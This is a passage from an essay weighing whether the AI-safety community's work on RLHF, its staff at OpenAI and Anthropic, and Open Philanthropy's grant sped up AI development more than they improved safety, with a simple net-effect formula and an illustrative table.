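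The critic wanted to see RLHF teams at other companies that had formed independently of Christiano's circle. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but the company's founders came from OpenAI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI to continue Christiano's early work on applying RLHF to language models. He later moved to DeepMind, so a team there would not have been fully independent either. The critic also thought that if RLHF had been certain to arrive, a rival would have used it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens the argument. Without OpenAI, a delay of a year or two, or longer, is plausible.

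Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but this supports his critics' case as much as his own. If it was valuable to start the next stage of safety research a year early, it may also have been harmful to start the commercial race a year early.

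### The people who went to the companies

Christiano thought the strongest argument for harm was instead that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models. In an online discussion in 2023, a defender of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gave a much larger estimate. He thought that effective altruists and like-minded people working at OpenAI had brought AGI closer by about six months to three years, though he said this was more than other people he talked to believed. He thought the $30 million itself had a tiny effect by comparison, and did not think the grant had caused most of these people to work there.

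He still said it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because of its influence on OpenAI. Another participant thought the grant looked even worse if the speed-up was anywhere near that large.

For *Anonymous advice*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable. Eleven answered, and they disagreed sharply. One argued that a single extra person hardly matters, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. If progress depended simply on the number of researchers, one more person working for ten years would bring progress forward by 0.6 days.

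Another of the eleven replied, in effect, that researchers are not interchangeable because the best ones account for much of the progress. By the same arithmetic, someone a hundred times as productive as the average researcher would bring AI forward by two months. The average is an especially poor guide to OpenAI in 2017, when its small safety team included its future vice president of research. The person who made the calculation also conceded that it does not apply to large actors such as labs and funders. It presumably also does not apply to a community that sends many people to the same few companies.

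But much of the progress came from people with no connection to the community. Christiano pointed out that language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern chatbots. Alec Radford at OpenAI, who was not motivated by alignment, introduced the training method that GPT models use. This makes it hard to accept an estimate that the community sped up AI by three years, but it may still have had a smaller effect on how quickly OpenAI turned those ideas into larger models.

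Whether the influence was worth the speed-up depends partly on the job. One 80,000 Hours respondent favoured a capabilities role for someone senior who would press the company to work on risk. The respondent opposed it for junior employees unless they aimed to learn skills and stayed in touch with people worried about AI. Another warned that staff at these labs tend to come to believe alignment will be fairly easy, partly through motivated reasoning. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team suggests that even senior people could not count on getting what they asked for.

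### The community's approval

Benjamin Hoffman warned in 2017 that Open Philanthropy's grant would serve as an endorsement of OpenAI. Critics now make the same argument about the effect on investors and officials, who could see that the people most worried about AI were willing to fund, advise and work for the companies building it. One respondent to 80,000 Hours thought it unacceptable even to make AI companies look profitable and fundable, because this attracts more companies.

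In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published on 3 January 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Holden Karnofsky about the risk that his giving might do harm. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy tries hard to understand the possible harm before making a large grant, and goes ahead if it still expects more good than harm. He did not accept that OpenAI was "a negative force" and called the question highly debatable. He treated the grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, as a separate matter.

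This separation is fair, because a director can improve a company that should not exist. But it doesn't answer the charge about legitimacy, because the seat that gave Karnofsky influence also showed the community's approval. Karnofsky was probably speaking before ChatGPT came out, since he described the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed in November 2022, as a current donor. His answer therefore cannot be taken as a judgement on the race that followed.

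The companies also gave legitimacy to the community's concerns. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis made it easier for officials to take the risk seriously when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They signed partly because the community had spent years talking to people like them. Nobody has measured how much legitimacy either side gave the other. The companies had famous founders and, by 2023, a hugely popular product, so the community's approval probably mattered most for recruiting people who already worried about AI.

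### A new competitor

Anthropic is the hardest case for defenders of the strategy, because its founders created another frontier developer instead of only advising an existing one. By late 2026 the company was worth about $2 trillion and had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. One expert who answered 80,000 Hours called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI on the grounds that the most safety-minded developers should reach AGI first. The expert did not name Anthropic, but the description fits the reasoning behind the company.

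In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%, and enmity would have to fall by a third to bring it back to 50%. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic have been poor, which suggests that enmity did not fall. But the model assumes that every team has the same motives, so it leaves out the possibility that the newcomer is more careful than the others, which is the case for Anthropic.

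Anthropic's defenders reasonably point out that Dario Amodei and his colleagues were already making OpenAI's models more capable and would have continued if they had stayed. Anthropic therefore added less to the total effort to advance AI than its size suggests, at least at first. Its scaling policy also led to similar policies at rival companies and then to laws.

The argument that it would have happened anyway is weaker for investment. Anthropic's investors might have given some of the same money to OpenAI or Google, but a rival with strong products gives every other company a reason to spend more. Anthropic probably made AI arrive sooner, although nobody has a good estimate of how much. The case for founding it therefore depends on safety gains large enough to outweigh the speedup.

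### Putting numbers on it

All four disputes involve weighing a speed-up against a gain in safety. The underlying idea is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. According to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the term comes from a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. A rough estimate needs five inputs:

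- S, the months by which the community's work would bring AGI forward if nobody else would have done the same
- p, the chance that the same speed-up would have happened anyway
- G, the safety gain, measured in months of extra progress in safety research
- q, the chance that the safety gain would have happened anyway
- w, the months of safety progress needed to make up for each month lost

The net effect, in months of safety progress, is then

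(1 − q) × G − (1 − p) × S × w

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates of what happened. The starting case assumes a six-month speed-up with an 80% chance that it would have happened anyway, a four-month safety gain with a 50% chance that it would have happened anyway, and w = 1. Each later row changes one input.

| Assumption | Calculation | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 × 1 | +0.8 months |
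| Speed-up of two weeks | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 | +1.9 months |
| Speed-up of three years | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 36 × 1 | −5.2 months |
| 50% chance the speed-up would have happened anyway | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 × 1 | −1.0 months |
| 80% chance the safety gain would have happened anyway | 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 × 1 | −0.4 months |
| Three months of safety progress needed for each month lost | 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 × 3 | −1.6 months |

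In the starting case, the verdict changes from good to bad when p falls below 67%. Neither side can say with any confidence whether p is 60% or 75%.

The argument that others would have done the same anyway can change the result from harm to benefit only if p is higher than q. If they are equal, the formula becomes (1 − p) × (G − S × w), and a higher p only brings the result closer to zero. A p higher than q means that companies would have made AI more capable without the community but would have neglected safety. This is plausible for research on problems that do not affect sales, but much less plausible for RLHF, which companies had a commercial reason to develop anyway.

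The value of w depends on whether safety research can catch up. One 80,000 Hours respondent imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that can last only five years after AGI is invented. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, so they would need ten years beforehand for the other half. If AGI arrived after eight years, they would run out of time with a tenth of the problem unsolved. Extra researchers would not help if each step had to wait for the previous one. Christiano thinks most useful safety work will happen when AI is much closer to being dangerous. If he is right, losing a month early on would matter little.

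In an online exchange about the grant, a defender thought that speeding up the race by 0.001% would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic thought a speed-up of 0.1% might outweigh the 5%, but was uncertain enough that a good argument could change their mind. If AGI were 20 years away, 0.001% would be less than two hours and 0.1% about a week. A third participant took OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for Superalignment as a sign that the grant had been worthwhile, but OpenAI then fell far short of the promise.

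### What evidence could settle

A lab could test how much RLHF matters to a product by training two versions of a model on the same data, one with RLHF and one without, and having ordinary users and people trying to provoke abusive output compare them blind. This would largely settle the argument between Christiano and his critic about the technique, though the results for today's models might differ from those for the models of 2022.

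Researchers could ask early staff at OpenAI and Anthropic why they joined, whether the community's advice or approval influenced them, and what they would have done otherwise. Their memories would be imperfect, but even rough answers would be better than the current guesses. Internal records could show how much people from the community contributed to the work on larger models. Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, and the company's plans from 2022 might show how soon it meant to offer one to the public.

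Such plans still couldn't show what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed, because Google was already watching OpenAI when it made them. Similarly, no record can show whether OpenAI would have been more or less careful if Anthropic's founders had stayed, or whether investors would have funded another lab in Anthropic's place. Evidence about w may come later, if researchers learn how hard alignment is and which parts of the work could not have started earlier.
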